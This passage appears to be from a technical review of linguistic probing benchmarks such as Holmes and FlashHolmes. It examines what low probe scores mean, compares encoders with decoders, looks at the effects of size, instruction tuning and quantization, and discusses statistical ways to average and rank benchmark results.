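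The causality result is the weakest. It depends on 17 training tokens and eight test tokens, and nearly half of the 25 are the word "for". The probe found six of the eight test tokens and wrongly flagged six others, for an F1 of 0.60. Bei and colleagues also found that their labels were inconsistent. They labeled "for" as causality in "what an establishment it would be for one of them" but as "others" in "What a fine thing for our girls". The study shows that BERT's vectors help to sort words into rough narrative categories, but not that they represent a plot.

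### Why functional scores are low

A low score in semantics, reasoning or discourse can mean that the encoder lacks the information. It can also result from problems with the labels, too few training examples, or averaging many token vectors into one.

The labels explain a good deal. Koto and colleagues repeated the rhetorical-relation task in three other languages, with a separate BERT for each.

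| Language | Training pairs | Relation labels | Share of the commonest label | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 6,159 | 4 | 57% | 68% |
| English | 16,903 | 18 | 37% | 65% |
| Spanish | 2,042 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| German | 1,892 | 31 | 11% | 35% |

The Chinese model has the highest accuracy and the German model by far the lowest. But the Chinese model is only 11 points more accurate than always giving the same answer, while the German model is 24 points more accurate, so the ranking mostly reflects how many labels each treebank has. Labels can also be inconsistent, as with Bei and colleagues' "for", or depend on the theory behind them. Eichin and colleagues had to build their 17 classes because four schools of annotation use different names for overlapping relations. A score of 100% is also not a realistic target, since even fully fine-tuned encoders reach only about 73%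 on English rhetorical relations.

Too little training data is a second cause of low scores. On the connective task, the German probe had 900 training examples and 15 labels, and it never scored above 45%. Always answering "other" would have scored 43%. The English probe had 10,000 examples and the same number of labels, and it reached 59% against a baseline of 20%. The German model did much better than a constant answer on other discourse tasks, so lack of data is the most likely reason for the German result. Waldis and colleagues report that some Holmes datasets are too hard for every model, either because they are too small or because the phenomenon is too complex. FlashHolmes presumably has more datasets that are too small.

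Averaging is harder to assess. Besides diluting the evidence of a single word in a long span, it causes a problem when the probe has to compare two spans. With averages $a$ and $b$, a linear probe computes

$$w_1 \cdot a + w_2 \cdot b + c,$$

so the effect of the first span on the score is the same whatever the second one contains. The probe can recognise a contrast between two spans only if the encoder has already compared them and stored the result in their vectors. Koto and colleagues' hidden layer lets their probe make some of the comparison itself, and this may be one reason why their discourse results look better than Holmes's. But a single vector does not always lose the information. The nearly perfect probes for subject and verb worked from one vector per sentence, with thousands of training examples. Koto and colleagues also found that averaging generally did worse than the start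 marker in BERT's last layers, which is a reason to try both.

For some phenomena, the information does seem to be missing. Koto and colleagues could reconstruct sentence order at best weakly from any layer of their seven models, despite having 8,000 training examples and unambiguous labels. BERT scores at chance on "let alone" in a test that uses no probe, averaging or label set, and larger encoders pass the same test. This shows only that the meaning of "let alone" does not affect BERT's predictions in the right way, and a probe might still find a trace of it.

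A tester can separate most of these causes by training the probe on increasing amounts of data. If the score is still rising at the largest size, the dataset is too small to judge the encoder. If the score has levelled off, the tester can fine-tune the encoder on the same labels. No improvement suggests a problem with the labels or a limit of the encoder itself. A large improvement suggests that the frozen vectors either lack the information or hold it in a form the probe cannot use, and the easiest way to find out which is to try another layer or pooling rule.

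## Comparing architectures, sizes and training methods

Holmes tests 59 models on the same datasets, which allows comparisons between kinds of model as well as fields of linguistics. Waldis and colleagues compared encoders with decoders, small models with large ones, and instruction-tuned models with their untuned versions. None of the models is newer than 2024, and the encoders are older still, so the results may not hold for current models.

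### Small encoders against small decoders

Waldis and colleagues had no large encoders to test, so they restricted this comparison to models with up to 220 million parameters.

| | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Models | ALBERT, BERT, DeBERTa, DeBERTa-v3, ELECTRA, RoBERTa | GPT-2, and two sizes of Pythia in two versions each |
| Parameters | 10 to 110 million | 70 to 160 million |
| Training text | 16 to 160 GB | GPT-2: 40 GB; Pythia: 207 or 300 billion tokens |
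| Mean winning rate | 52% | 21% |

The paper's text mentions five encoders and six decoders, but its list of models has six encoders and five decoders, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

The winning rates must come from comparisons with all 59 models in Holmes. If the comparisons covered only these eleven, the rates would average about 50%, because every comparison without a tie has one winner, but they average only 38%. A rate of 52% therefore corresponds to an average place of 29, and 21% to 47. The small encoders beat about half of all the models, although 41 of the 59 have more than 220 million parameters. Their lead over the small decoders is widest in morphology and syntax.

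Waldis and colleagues also measured the probes' accuracy on each of the 20 most common tokens in three part-of-speech datasets. Median accuracy was higher with BERT and RoBERTa than with GPT-2, which is about the same size, and accuracy varied less from token to token. Pythia with 12 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 70 billion did better than GPT-2 on both measures, but neither matched the encoders, even though Llama-2 is over 600 times the size of BERT.

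### What a decoder cannot know about an early word

Their explanation is that a decoder has little context for words near the start of a text, so even a common word like "the" gets unstable vectors that depend on its position. Some words also can't be tagged reliably without the words that follow them. In "Ann saw her dog", "her" is a possessive pronoun, while in "Ann saw her leave" it is a personal pronoun, and OntoNotes tags the two differently. A decoder computes the same vector for "her" in both sentences because the preceding words are the same. A probe must then give both the same tag and get one wrong, whichever layer it uses and however large the model is. An encoder's vector for "her" can also draw on "dog" or "leave".

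This explanation works less well for "the", which a probe can tag without context because it is almost always a determiner. An encoder's vectors for "the" also vary with context, so variation alone can't explain a decoder's lower score. The choice of layer is a more likely cause, since a decoder's last layer is specialised for predicting the next word. If so, probing a middle layer would probably close part of the gap on words like "the", while the gap on words like "her" would remain.

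### How far the comparison holds

The encoders did better than the decoders despite training on far less text. BERT was trained on 16 GB, while Pythia's 300 billion tokens are more than 1,000 GB at about four characters per token. The choice of decoders weakens the comparison more than the difference in training data does, because four of the five are small Pythia models. The 21% is therefore mostly a result about one family.

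Comparing encoders by their last layer alone may also be unfair. *MoLEx* (2025) reports that RoBERTa's last layer does particularly well on almost all of the study's linguistic probes, whereas earlier work found a different pattern for BERT. *MoLEx* suggests that RoBERTa's improved training recipe may be the reason. RoBERTa's lead over BERT in a last-layer benchmark could therefore partly reflect which layers encode linguistic information in each model.

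Some newer decoders encode grammar very clearly. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on BLiMP and tested them on a different, artificially generated set of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. For six decoders from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo families, the probes scored a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one 97% or 98% of the time. The smallest decoder (1 billion parameters) did about as well as the largest (9 billion). These scores are too close to the maximum to rank the models, but they make it doubtful that decoders in general are poor at grammar.

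FLAN-UL2, an instruction-tuned encoder-decoder with 20 billion parameters, ranked first overall in Holmes, though different models led in different fields. Waldis and colleagues do not specify whether an encoder-decoder's vectors come from its encoder half or its decoder half. If they come from the encoder half, where each token can draw on the whole text, FLAN-UL2's success supports the explanation about context. The safest conclusion from Holmes is that encoders are the best choice among small models of that generation, especially for tasks about words and grammar.

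### Size

The Pythia and T5 families give the clearest evidence on the effect of model size, because all the models in each family were trained on the same kind and amount of text.

| | Pythia (decoders) | T5 (encoder-decoders) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of sizes | 70 million to 12 billion | 60 million to 11 billion |
| Mean winning rate | 20% to 60% | 40% to 70% |
| Clearest gains | above 0.5 billion | above 1 billion |

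In morphology and syntax, winning rates are low for the smallest models, jump at the thresholds in the table, and then grow slowly as models get larger. In semantics, reasoning and discourse, the rates start higher and rise continuously. Waldis and colleagues suggest that extra parameters help a model capture which words occur near each other, but that more distant and complex patterns, such as rhetorical relations, remain difficult.

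A simpler explanation for the different starting points is that when scores on a dataset differ mostly by chance, every model wins about half its comparisons, which raises a weak model's win rate towards 50%. On many discourse and reasoning datasets, models score close to what a constant answer would get, so small models would start higher on these even if they had learned nothing about discourse. Plotting task scores instead of win rates would show whether the two groups of fields really develop differently.

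Vector length also complicates comparisons between model sizes. The smallest Pythia model has vectors of 512 numbers and the largest 5,120, so the largest model's probe is ten times as big. Holmes includes only one size of each of its six encoders, so it can't show whether larger encoders do better.

### Instruction tuning

The table breaks down the eleven comparisons between instruction-tuned models and their untuned versions by field. The changes are in percentage points of the mean winning rate.

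| Field | Published average | Average of the eleven rows | Models that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | +10 | +12 | 9 |
| Syntax | +5 | +5 | 8 |
| Reasoning | +4 | +3 | 8 |
| Discourse | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| Semantics | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Overall | +2 | +2 | 6 |

The published averages don't quite match the rows, but the pattern is the same. Waldis and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes models better at "mimicking language than understanding it", since the gains are largest in the formal fields. These numbers are limited evidence for that, because reasoning, a functional field, gained almost as much as syntax, and the morphology average depends heavily on FLAN-UL2, which gained 41 points. Without FLAN-UL2, the morphology average falls to 9 points. The loss in semantics is small but fairly consistent, with six models losing and three gaining.

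Larger models seem to benefit more from instruction tuning. The chat version of Llama-2 scored 2 points lower overall than the base model at 7 billion parameters, but 4 points higher at 13 billion and 10 points higher at 70 billion. Based on models built from the 13-billion version, Waldis and colleagues argue that the quality of the instructions matters more than their number.

| Model | Training instructions | Overall change | Change in reasoning |
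|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 27,500 | +4 | +7 |
| Vicuna | 125,000 | +7 | +8 |
| Tülu-2 | 330,000 | −4 | +1 |
| Orca-2 | 817,000 | −3 | +3 |

The two models with the fewest instructions did best, which fits the argument, but four models that differ in many other ways can't establish it. The comparison also includes no measure of quality. Waldis and colleagues think Orca-2's reasoning score reflects its specialisation in reasoning. The table gives little support for this, because Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat gained more than twice as much without that specialisation.

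### Encoders released since 2024

Published Holmes results are hard to find for newer encoders such as the released versions of ModernBERT, EuroBERT (a multilingual encoder from 2025) and the Ettin models. Developers still mostly report results on practical tasks. *NeoBERT* (2025), for example, introduces an encoder with results on GLUE and MTEB, and justifies GLUE by its wide use while acknowledging its limitations. NeoBERT scored 89.0% on GLUE, about the same as earlier models with 100 to 150 million more parameters, but this doesn't show whether the newer design changed what the vectors contain. The closest evidence on that question is the FlashHolmes comparison by Lequeu and colleagues, who trained their own small encoders using NeoBERT's design.

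ModernBERT appears in the studies of sentence roles and rhetorical questions, but those studies used different data and probes, so their results can't be combined into a profile of the model.

The Ettin family would allow a much fairer comparison of architectures than the one in Holmes. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained its paired encoders and decoders in six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens of the same text. The two models in a pair have the same number of layers and the same vector length, and differ only in the context each token can draw on and in the training task. Their probes would therefore be the same size, and differences in training text could not explain a gap between their probing scores.

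So far, the comparison rests on practical tasks. On MNLI, the largest inference task in GLUE, the encoder scored 89.2 and the decoder 85.6 at 150 million parameters. At 1 billion, the scores were 91.8 and 89.9. The encoder's lead persists under equal conditions but shrinks with size. Weller and colleagues also trained finished decoders for another 50 billion tokens on masked words, with access to context on both sides. An encoder with 400 million parameters still beat a converted decoder with 1 billion on MNLI. Giving a decoder right-hand context late in training apparently does not make it as good as an encoder, at least with this amount of extra training.

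Running Holmes on the twelve Ettin models would take about seven GPU-hours of encoding, if the time grows in proportion to size, since they have about 3.3 billion parameters in total. Weller and colleagues also released checkpoints of each model, saved every 8.5 billion tokens, so a tester could trace when each phenomenon becomes decodable during training.

### Models that predict brain activity badly

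Two studies from 2026 use FlashHolmes to measure the effect of changing a model. Both start from the finding that language models' vectors can partly predict people's brain activity during reading or listening. Merlin and Toneva (2026) investigated whether a model needs this property to do well on linguistic tasks in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*.

They used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on the same texts with two objectives,

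$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}}.$$

The first term keeps the model good at predicting words. For the second, a linear layer on top of the model learns to predict the scans from the model's vectors. The training signal changes sign on its way back into the model, so the linear layer gets better at predicting the scans while the model changes its vectors to make the prediction harder.

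The control models had the same training, but with the scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the words. A third group trained without the sign reversal, to predict the scans better. Merlin and Toneva kept only the pairs in which the misaligned model predicted brain activity significantly worse than its control but predicted words about as well.

They then ran FlashHolmes with six seeds per dataset and counted a win only when a statistical test found a significant difference. This is stricter than Holmes's winning rate, and no third model can affect the result. However, the seeds account only for randomness in probe training, not for the choice of the few training sentences that FlashHolmes keeps.

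| Model and texts | Overall result for the misaligned model | Fields with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | significantly worse | all five |
| BERT, *Moth Radio Hour* | significantly worse | syntax, semantics |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | worse, just short of significance (p = 0.055) | none |
| GPT-2, *Moth Radio Hour* | inconsistent | none |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | significantly worse | syntax, semantics |
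| Llama, *Moth Radio Hour* | significantly worse | syntax, morphology |

Averaged over all six combinations, the misaligned models performed significantly worse overall and had lower win rates in every field, but the difference was not significant in any single field. In the last GPT-2 case, the training had barely reduced the model's ability to predict the scans. Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is crucial for linguistic competence.

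The evidence supports a weaker claim. Brain activity during reading depends on the words, their meanings and sentence structure, so vectors that no longer predict it have probably lost some of that information. We would then expect probing scores to fall whether or not resembling a brain helps the model. The shuffled control doesn't settle this, because a model's vectors can predict little in shuffled scans, which leaves the reversed signal little to remove. A stronger control would train the model to remove something else that is predictable from text, such as word frequency, and check whether the scores fall as much.

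Models trained to better predict brain scans beat the shuffled controls in all six combinations, with significant average gains in syntax and semantics. They also significantly beat the unmodified models in four of the six, so training on brain data may help.

### Small and quantized models

*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* compares decoders from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It measures how well each model's vectors predict the brain activity of nine people listening to stories, and it runs FlashHolmes as a separate measure of linguistic information. Models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity about as well as much larger ones, but those with 1 or 1.5 billion did clearly worse. Two common quantization methods, AWQ and SmoothQuant, mostly preserved prediction accuracy, while a third, GPTQ, slightly reduced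 it.

For FlashHolmes, the study gives scores on 14 tasks instead of field averages. These are six of them, for the uncompressed models.

| Task | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Bridging (span pairs) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Negation spans | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
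| Object animacy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Object gender | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Island effects (adjuncts) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The paper concludes that linguistic competence and brain alignment do not always go together. It reports that compression damages models' handling of discourse, syntax and morphology but leaves their brain predictions largely intact, while the smallest models keep their linguistic scores but predict brain activity less well.

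The claim about the smallest models has some support. Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters has the same average score as the 3-billion version, but its brain predictions are clearly worse (0.85 against 0.92, where 1 is roughly the accuracy possible from another person's scans). However, the brain scores come from each model's best layer, usually near the middle. If the FlashHolmes runs used the last layer, which is the benchmark's default, the two scores come from different layers.

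The claim about compression is much weaker, because the scores show signs of copying errors. Its main evidence is that GPTQ cuts the bridging scores of the 3-billion-parameter models from 0.80 to between 0.41 and 0.43. But the GPTQ versions of Qwen and Llama have scores identical to three decimals on all three discourse tasks, which is very unlikely for two different models. The GPTQ version of the 3-billion Qwen also has the same score as the SmoothQuant version of the 1.5-billion Qwen on seven of the eight tasks listed under morphology, semantics and syntax. GPTQ changes the 3-billion Llama's 11 scores outside discourse by at most 0.005.

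The paper's conclusion that discourse scores rise substantially with size has similar problems. Coreference scores rise sharply in the largest models, but scores on both bridging tasks fall. The largest Qwen and Llama models also have identical scores on three of the 14 tasks, so their runs may have used a different set-up from the smaller models'. The paper also labels two tasks as morphology that concern the depth and length of phrases, which Holmes classifies as syntax. Until someone reruns the benchmark and reports results for all its datasets, these results are not good evidence about how quantization affects linguistic information.

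## What averages and rankings hide

Most published results from Holmes and FlashHolmes are field averages or rankings built from them. When Lequeu and colleagues compared their new encoder with competing models, they published scores for every phenomenon as well as field averages, so readers can redo the averaging and see what it leaves out.

### An encoder with a separate stream for position

Self-attention by itself does not encode word order, so an encoder needs an extra signal for position. BERT adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's starting vector. T5 uses relative position, in which a learned number that depends on the distance between two tokens raises or lowers the attention between them. Many recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that determine attention by an angle that depends on the token's position. Relative and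 rotary encoding change only the attention weights and add no position vector to the token's vector.

Lequeu and colleagues trained an encoder of each kind and one with a new design, all with six layers, on about 22 billion tokens. In the new design, each token has 720 numbers for its content and a separate 48 for its position. The attention from token $i$ to token $j$ depends on the sum

$$\text{content match}_{ij} + \text{position match}_{ij} + \text{distance bias}_{ij}.$$

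The resulting weights mix content vectors with content vectors and position vectors with position vectors. The two streams exchange information only in the small network at the end of each layer. When the researchers split that network in two as well, the position stream stopped encoding where sentences begin and end.

The model predicts masked words from the 720 content numbers alone, which matters because of how standard encoders behave. The researchers trained linear probes to predict each token's position in a 512-token text. They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions account for.

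| Encoder | First layer | Fifth layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Relative position | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| New design | 0.99 | 0.92 | not tested |

The encoder with absolute position loses most of its position information in its last layer. (The paper's table gives 0.24 for that layer, but its text gives 0.34.) Predicting a masked word depends mainly on content, so training apparently removes position information. To test this, the researchers trained a version of the new design that predicts words from all 768 numbers. Its position information also fell sharply in the last layer, which is good evidence for their explanation. The loss also matters for Holmes, which by default probes only the last layer.

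They expected the preserved position information to improve linguistic representations, and used FlashHolmes to check.

| Field | Absolute (720) | Relative (720) | RoPE (720) | RoPE (768) | New design (720 + 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Syntax | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Semantics | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Reasoning | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
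| Discourse | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The fairest comparison is with the 768-dimensional RoPE encoder, because its vectors are the same length as the new design's. The new design scores higher in four fields and lower in morphology.

### Three averages of the same scores

An overall score requires choosing weights. The dataset weights below are the counts Waldis and colleagues report for Holmes (19, 75, 67, 19 and 28). The phenomenon weights use the 65 separate scores.

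| Weighting | New design | RoPE (768) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each field equally | 0.528 | 0.516 | 0.012 |
| Each phenomenon equally | 0.564 | 0.548 | 0.016 |
| Each dataset equally | 0.564 | 0.545 | 0.019 |

The lead grows by more than half from the first row to the last, but the choice of weights here doesn't change the overall winner. If the other fields shared the remaining weight equally, morphology would need about 43% of the total before the RoPE encoder came out ahead.

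The choice of weighting does decide a narrower comparison, on Holmes's formal phenomena (morphology and syntax), so a paper could truthfully report either order. If the two fields count equally, the RoPE encoder leads by 0.680 to 0.675. If each dataset counts equally, the new design leads by 0.720 to 0.710, because syntax has four times as many datasets as morphology.

### Where the lead comes from

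The new design has the best score on 42 of the 65 phenomena, but 12 of those are ties. Three of its six best scores in reasoning are ties, with scores from 0.40 to 0.44, about what a probe gets on those phenomena by always giving the same answer. The detailed tables give the absolute and relative encoders identical scores on all 65 phenomena, although their field averages for discourse differ. This looks like a copying error, so the count of 42 was probably made without one of these encoders' true scores. Against the 768-number RoPE encoder alone, the new design scores higher on 35 phenomena, lower on 18 and the same on 12.

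A few phenomena account for much of the lead. In discourse, the new design scores 0.89 on sentence order and the wider RoPE encoder scores 0.63, a gap that makes up about half of the discourse lead. Lequeu and colleagues attribute it to preserving document structure, which is reasonable, but the explanation may be simpler. The probe's input includes the 48 position numbers, and a token's position in the text may directly reveal which sentence came first. Probing the 720 content numbers alone would show whether the content vectors have also improved, but the published FlashHolmes scores cover only the full vector. The part-of-speech tagging score also rises, from 0.60 to 0.71. Position in the text is unlikely to explain that, so the content vectors probably did improve in some respects.

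The averages also hide two large losses. The new design scores 0.57 on subject gender and 0.55 on object gender, while the wider RoPE encoder scores 0.68 and 0.67. These two results would matter more than the semantics average, which favours the new design, to someone choosing an encoder to work out whom "she" refers to.

### Width, seeds and missing spreads

The two RoPE encoders differ only in width, by 48 numbers per token. Widening the vectors raised the morphology score from 0.58 to 0.63. That gain of 0.05 is larger than the new design's largest gain over the 720-number encoders in any field, which was 0.04 in syntax.

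Width probably doesn't fully explain why the two RoPE encoders differ. Their scores are at least 0.05 apart on 11 of the 65 phenomena, and the narrower encoder is better on four of these. On tense, for example, it scores 0.91 and the wider one scores 0.84. There is no obvious reason for a slightly wider encoder to be worse at tense, so some of these differences probably come from random variation between training runs. The new design differs from the wider RoPE encoder by at least 0.05 on 20 phenomena, and some of those differences may also be random.

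The published results can't show whether a lead of 0.02 in syntax would survive retraining the encoders. Lequeu and colleagues average over five runs with different seeds, but the seeds appear to apply to the probes, as in Holmes, with a single trained copy of each encoder. Their tables give no spreads, but they report that scores on a dataset vary between runs with an average standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the difference between two encoders has an uncertainty of about 0.013 on one dataset and about 0.0015 averaged over 75 syntax datasets. A lead of 0.02 is therefore far too large to be an accident of probe training, but it could still be an accident of pre-training.

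The Holmes paper also dropped seven datasets, six of them on proto-roles, because at least one model's scores varied by more than 0.1 between runs. It calls the results on these datasets "statistically insignificant", but a large spread shows only that a measurement is noisy. Keeping the noisy datasets and reporting their uncertainty would be better, because dropping them changes the weights of the rest. The totals are also puzzling, because the paper gives FlashHolmes 215 datasets before the cut, when Holmes has 208 and FlashHolmes should have about 190.

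### Scores above chance

The new design scores 0.60 in morphology and 0.35 in discourse, but this doesn't mean that it encodes morphology better, because the two fields have different chance levels. A correction needs one floor that works for any number of labels. Suppose a guesser knows how common each label is but nothing about the individual examples. Label $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the data, and the guesser chooses it a share $q_k$ of the time. On a large test set, a fraction $p_k$ of those guesses will be right, and the guesser will find a fraction $q_k$ of the true cases, so

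$$F_1(k) = \frac{2\,p_k q_k}{p_k + q_k}.$$

The average over the labels is highest when the guesser chooses each label as often as it occurs, $q_k = p_k$. Each label's F1 is then $p_k$, and with $K$ labels the macro F1 is exactly $1/K$. No strategy without information can expect to do better, whatever the label frequencies. A natural correction is

$$C = \frac{F - 1/K}{1 - 1/K},$$

which is 0 for the best possible guess and 1 for a perfect probe.

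After correcting for chance, a macro F1 of 0.60 with two labels becomes (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. A macro F1 of 0.32 with 15 labels becomes (0.32 − 0.067) / 0.933 = 0.27, so the lower raw score is further above chance. A raw score of 0.32 has the higher corrected score whenever its task has seven or more labels.

The table applies the correction to the two encoders with 768-dimensional vectors. For part-of-speech tagging, it assumes a tag set of 17 labels, the smallest of the usual ones.

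| Phenomenon | Labels | RoPE (768), raw | New design, raw | RoPE (768), corrected | New design, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap | 2 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Part of speech | 17 or more | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Subject gender | 2 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 2 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Negation | 2 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Multi-hop composition | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

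Filler-gap and determiner-noun agreement are both formal phenomena, yet the probes nearly solve one and barely learn the other. With two labels, the correction also doubles every gap between scores, so the new design's deficit in morphology grows from 0.03 to 0.06.

Nearly all the reasoning datasets have two labels, and all five encoders average between 0.46 and 0.48 on reasoning, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. The new design leads by 0.01 there, but on average the probes find almost nothing in any of the encoders. A negative score after correction for chance doesn't prove that the information is missing, because probes trained on uneven labels tend to choose the most common label.

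Holmes does not rescale selectivity to account for the number of labels, so a perfect probe scores about 0.5 with two balanced labels and nearly 1 with 50. Pearson correlations need no correction for chance because their chance level is already 0, but they still measure something different from a corrected F1.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) argue in *What are the best systems?* that rescaling scores still fails to capture how hard each task is. This is a fair criticism of the formula above, which assumes that a score of 1 is attainable. One remedy is to replace the 1 in the denominator with a realistic ceiling, such as the score of a fine-tuned encoder. On English rhetorical relations, always giving the same answer gets an accuracy of 0.37, Koto and colleagues' frozen BERT got 0.65, and the best encoder that Kurfalı and Östling fine-tuned got 0.73. BERT's corrected accuracy is 0.44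 with a ceiling of 1 and 0.78 with a ceiling of 0.73. The ceiling has to be the same for every model in the comparison, and it adds another source of error.

### Datasets that count many times

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) treats choosing test items and combining their scores as two separate parts of improving a benchmark. In Holmes, the choice of datasets largely determines how the scores are combined, because phenomena with many datasets dominate any average over datasets. Together, argument structure and semantic proto-roles have 40 of the 208 datasets (20 each), slightly more than morphology and reasoning combined.

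Twenty datasets on one phenomenon don't provide 20 independent pieces of evidence. If the errors of $n$ datasets have an average correlation $\rho$ with one another, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent datasets. With 20 datasets and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for Holmes, but the proto-role datasets come from questions about the same kind of text span, so it may well be high.

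On semantics, the new design's published lead over the wider RoPE encoder is 0.03, which matches an average over datasets. If each of the 24 semantic phenomena counts equally, the lead falls to 0.01. The new design scores 0.16 on proto-roles and the RoPE encoder 0.10, and this difference, counted once for each of 14 or 20 datasets, accounts for more than half of the published lead. Both scores are very low, which means that much of the reported advantage comes from a phenomenon that neither encoder represents in a way the probes can use well.

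Some phenomena are also duplicated across fields. Anaphor agreement and subject-verb agreement are listed under both morphology and syntax, and negative polarity items under both syntax and semantics, so the 65 phenomena have only 62 distinct names. On anaphor agreement, the wider RoPE encoder scores higher than the new design in the morphology list (0.69 vs. 0.65) but lower in the syntax list (0.57 vs. 0.63).

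A standard remedy is to give each group of related datasets a fixed share of the total. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes two versions. In the weighted version, each dataset in a group of $n$ gets a weight of $1/n$. In the two-step version, the tester ranks the models within each group and then combines the group rankings. Either version would make the 20 proto-role datasets count as a single phenomenon. But a phenomenon with one small, noisy dataset would then count as much as one with 20 datasets. Weighting each group by $n_{\text{eff}}$ would be a compromise. With a correlation of 0.5, it would give proto-roles about twice the weight of a single dataset.

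### What an average captures

The case for averaging is that models good at one phenomenon tend to be good at others. Graichen and colleagues found that model rankings are highly consistent across the categories of BLiMP. An overall average then measures something real, and adding more phenomena makes it more precise. Holmes supports this less strongly, because its model rankings agree only moderately across fields (an average correlation of 0.55, and 0.44 for discourse).

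BLiMP is the easier case, since all its categories test acceptability in sentences made from templates. How much the models differ also matters. Suppose each field score is the sum of a general ability and a field-specific part with a standard deviation of 0.02. If general ability has a standard deviation of 0.10 across models, it explains 96% of the variance in each field's scores. If its standard deviation is only 0.01, it explains 20%. The models in Holmes vary widely and resemble the first situation, while encoders trained on the same text with the same number of layers resemble the second. The wider RoPE encoder, for example, is first in morphology and ties for last in semantics and discourse.

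An average works well for sorting very different models but poorly for choosing between similar encoders. Graichen and colleagues also warn that equally weighted composite scores can hide differences in difficulty and relevance, even within BLiMP.

### Replacing the mean

Several proposals compare the models with each other on each test instead of averaging their scores. Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, recommend the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength $\lambda$ such that

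$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B}.$$

With two systems, the Bradley–Terry model sets each one's strength to its number of wins. The study applied the model to 296 real evaluations of generated text, such as translations and summaries, in which an automatic metric scored every output. The mean and Bradley–Terry ordered only 9% of the pairs of systems differently, but they disagreed about the best system in about 30% of the evaluations according to the abstract and 40% according to the results table. Top systems tend to be close, so small changes in method affect their order most.

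The criticism applies less to a single probing dataset with right-or-wrong answers, because the encoder that wins more comparisons there also has the higher accuracy. The two methods can disagree when a benchmark combines datasets. The new design beat the wider RoPE encoder on 35 phenomena and lost on 18, which gives it a 66% chance of winning on a phenomenon where the two differ. If the phenomena were independent, a split this uneven would occur by luck only about 3% of the time. They are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

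Peyrard and colleagues accept that a system that is slightly worse on many easy cases and much better on a few hard ones will lose when only wins count. They reply that the test set should contain more hard cases. That works for a test set built to represent a particular use, but Holmes has 20 proto-role datasets because earlier researchers happened to annotate many properties.

Colombo and colleagues rank the systems on each task and look for the overall order that disagrees least with the separate rankings. Finding that order exactly is very slow when there are many systems, so they approximate it by adding up each system's places, a method called the Borda count. Their ranking has a rank correlation with the ranking by mean score of 0.92 on GLUE, 0.91 on SuperGLUE (its harder successor) and 0.82 on the multilingual benchmark XTREME, but the third-best system on XTREME by mean score falls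 to sixth. Their rankings also changed less than the rankings by mean when they left out some tasks, which is an advantage for a benchmark whose list of datasets is partly accidental.

The Borda count always gives the same ranking as Holmes's mean winning rate, so it too lets a new model change the order of the old ones. Rofin and colleagues started with two random GLUE systems, added others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the systems already there. This happened 8.0 times on average with the Borda count, 2.8 times with the Copeland rule, and never with the mean score. The Copeland rule ranks a system by how many rivals it beats on a majority of tasks, minus how many beat it. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on 57 school and professional subjects by accuracy, speed and length of output. In 44 of the subjects,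 adding one model reversed the order of two others.

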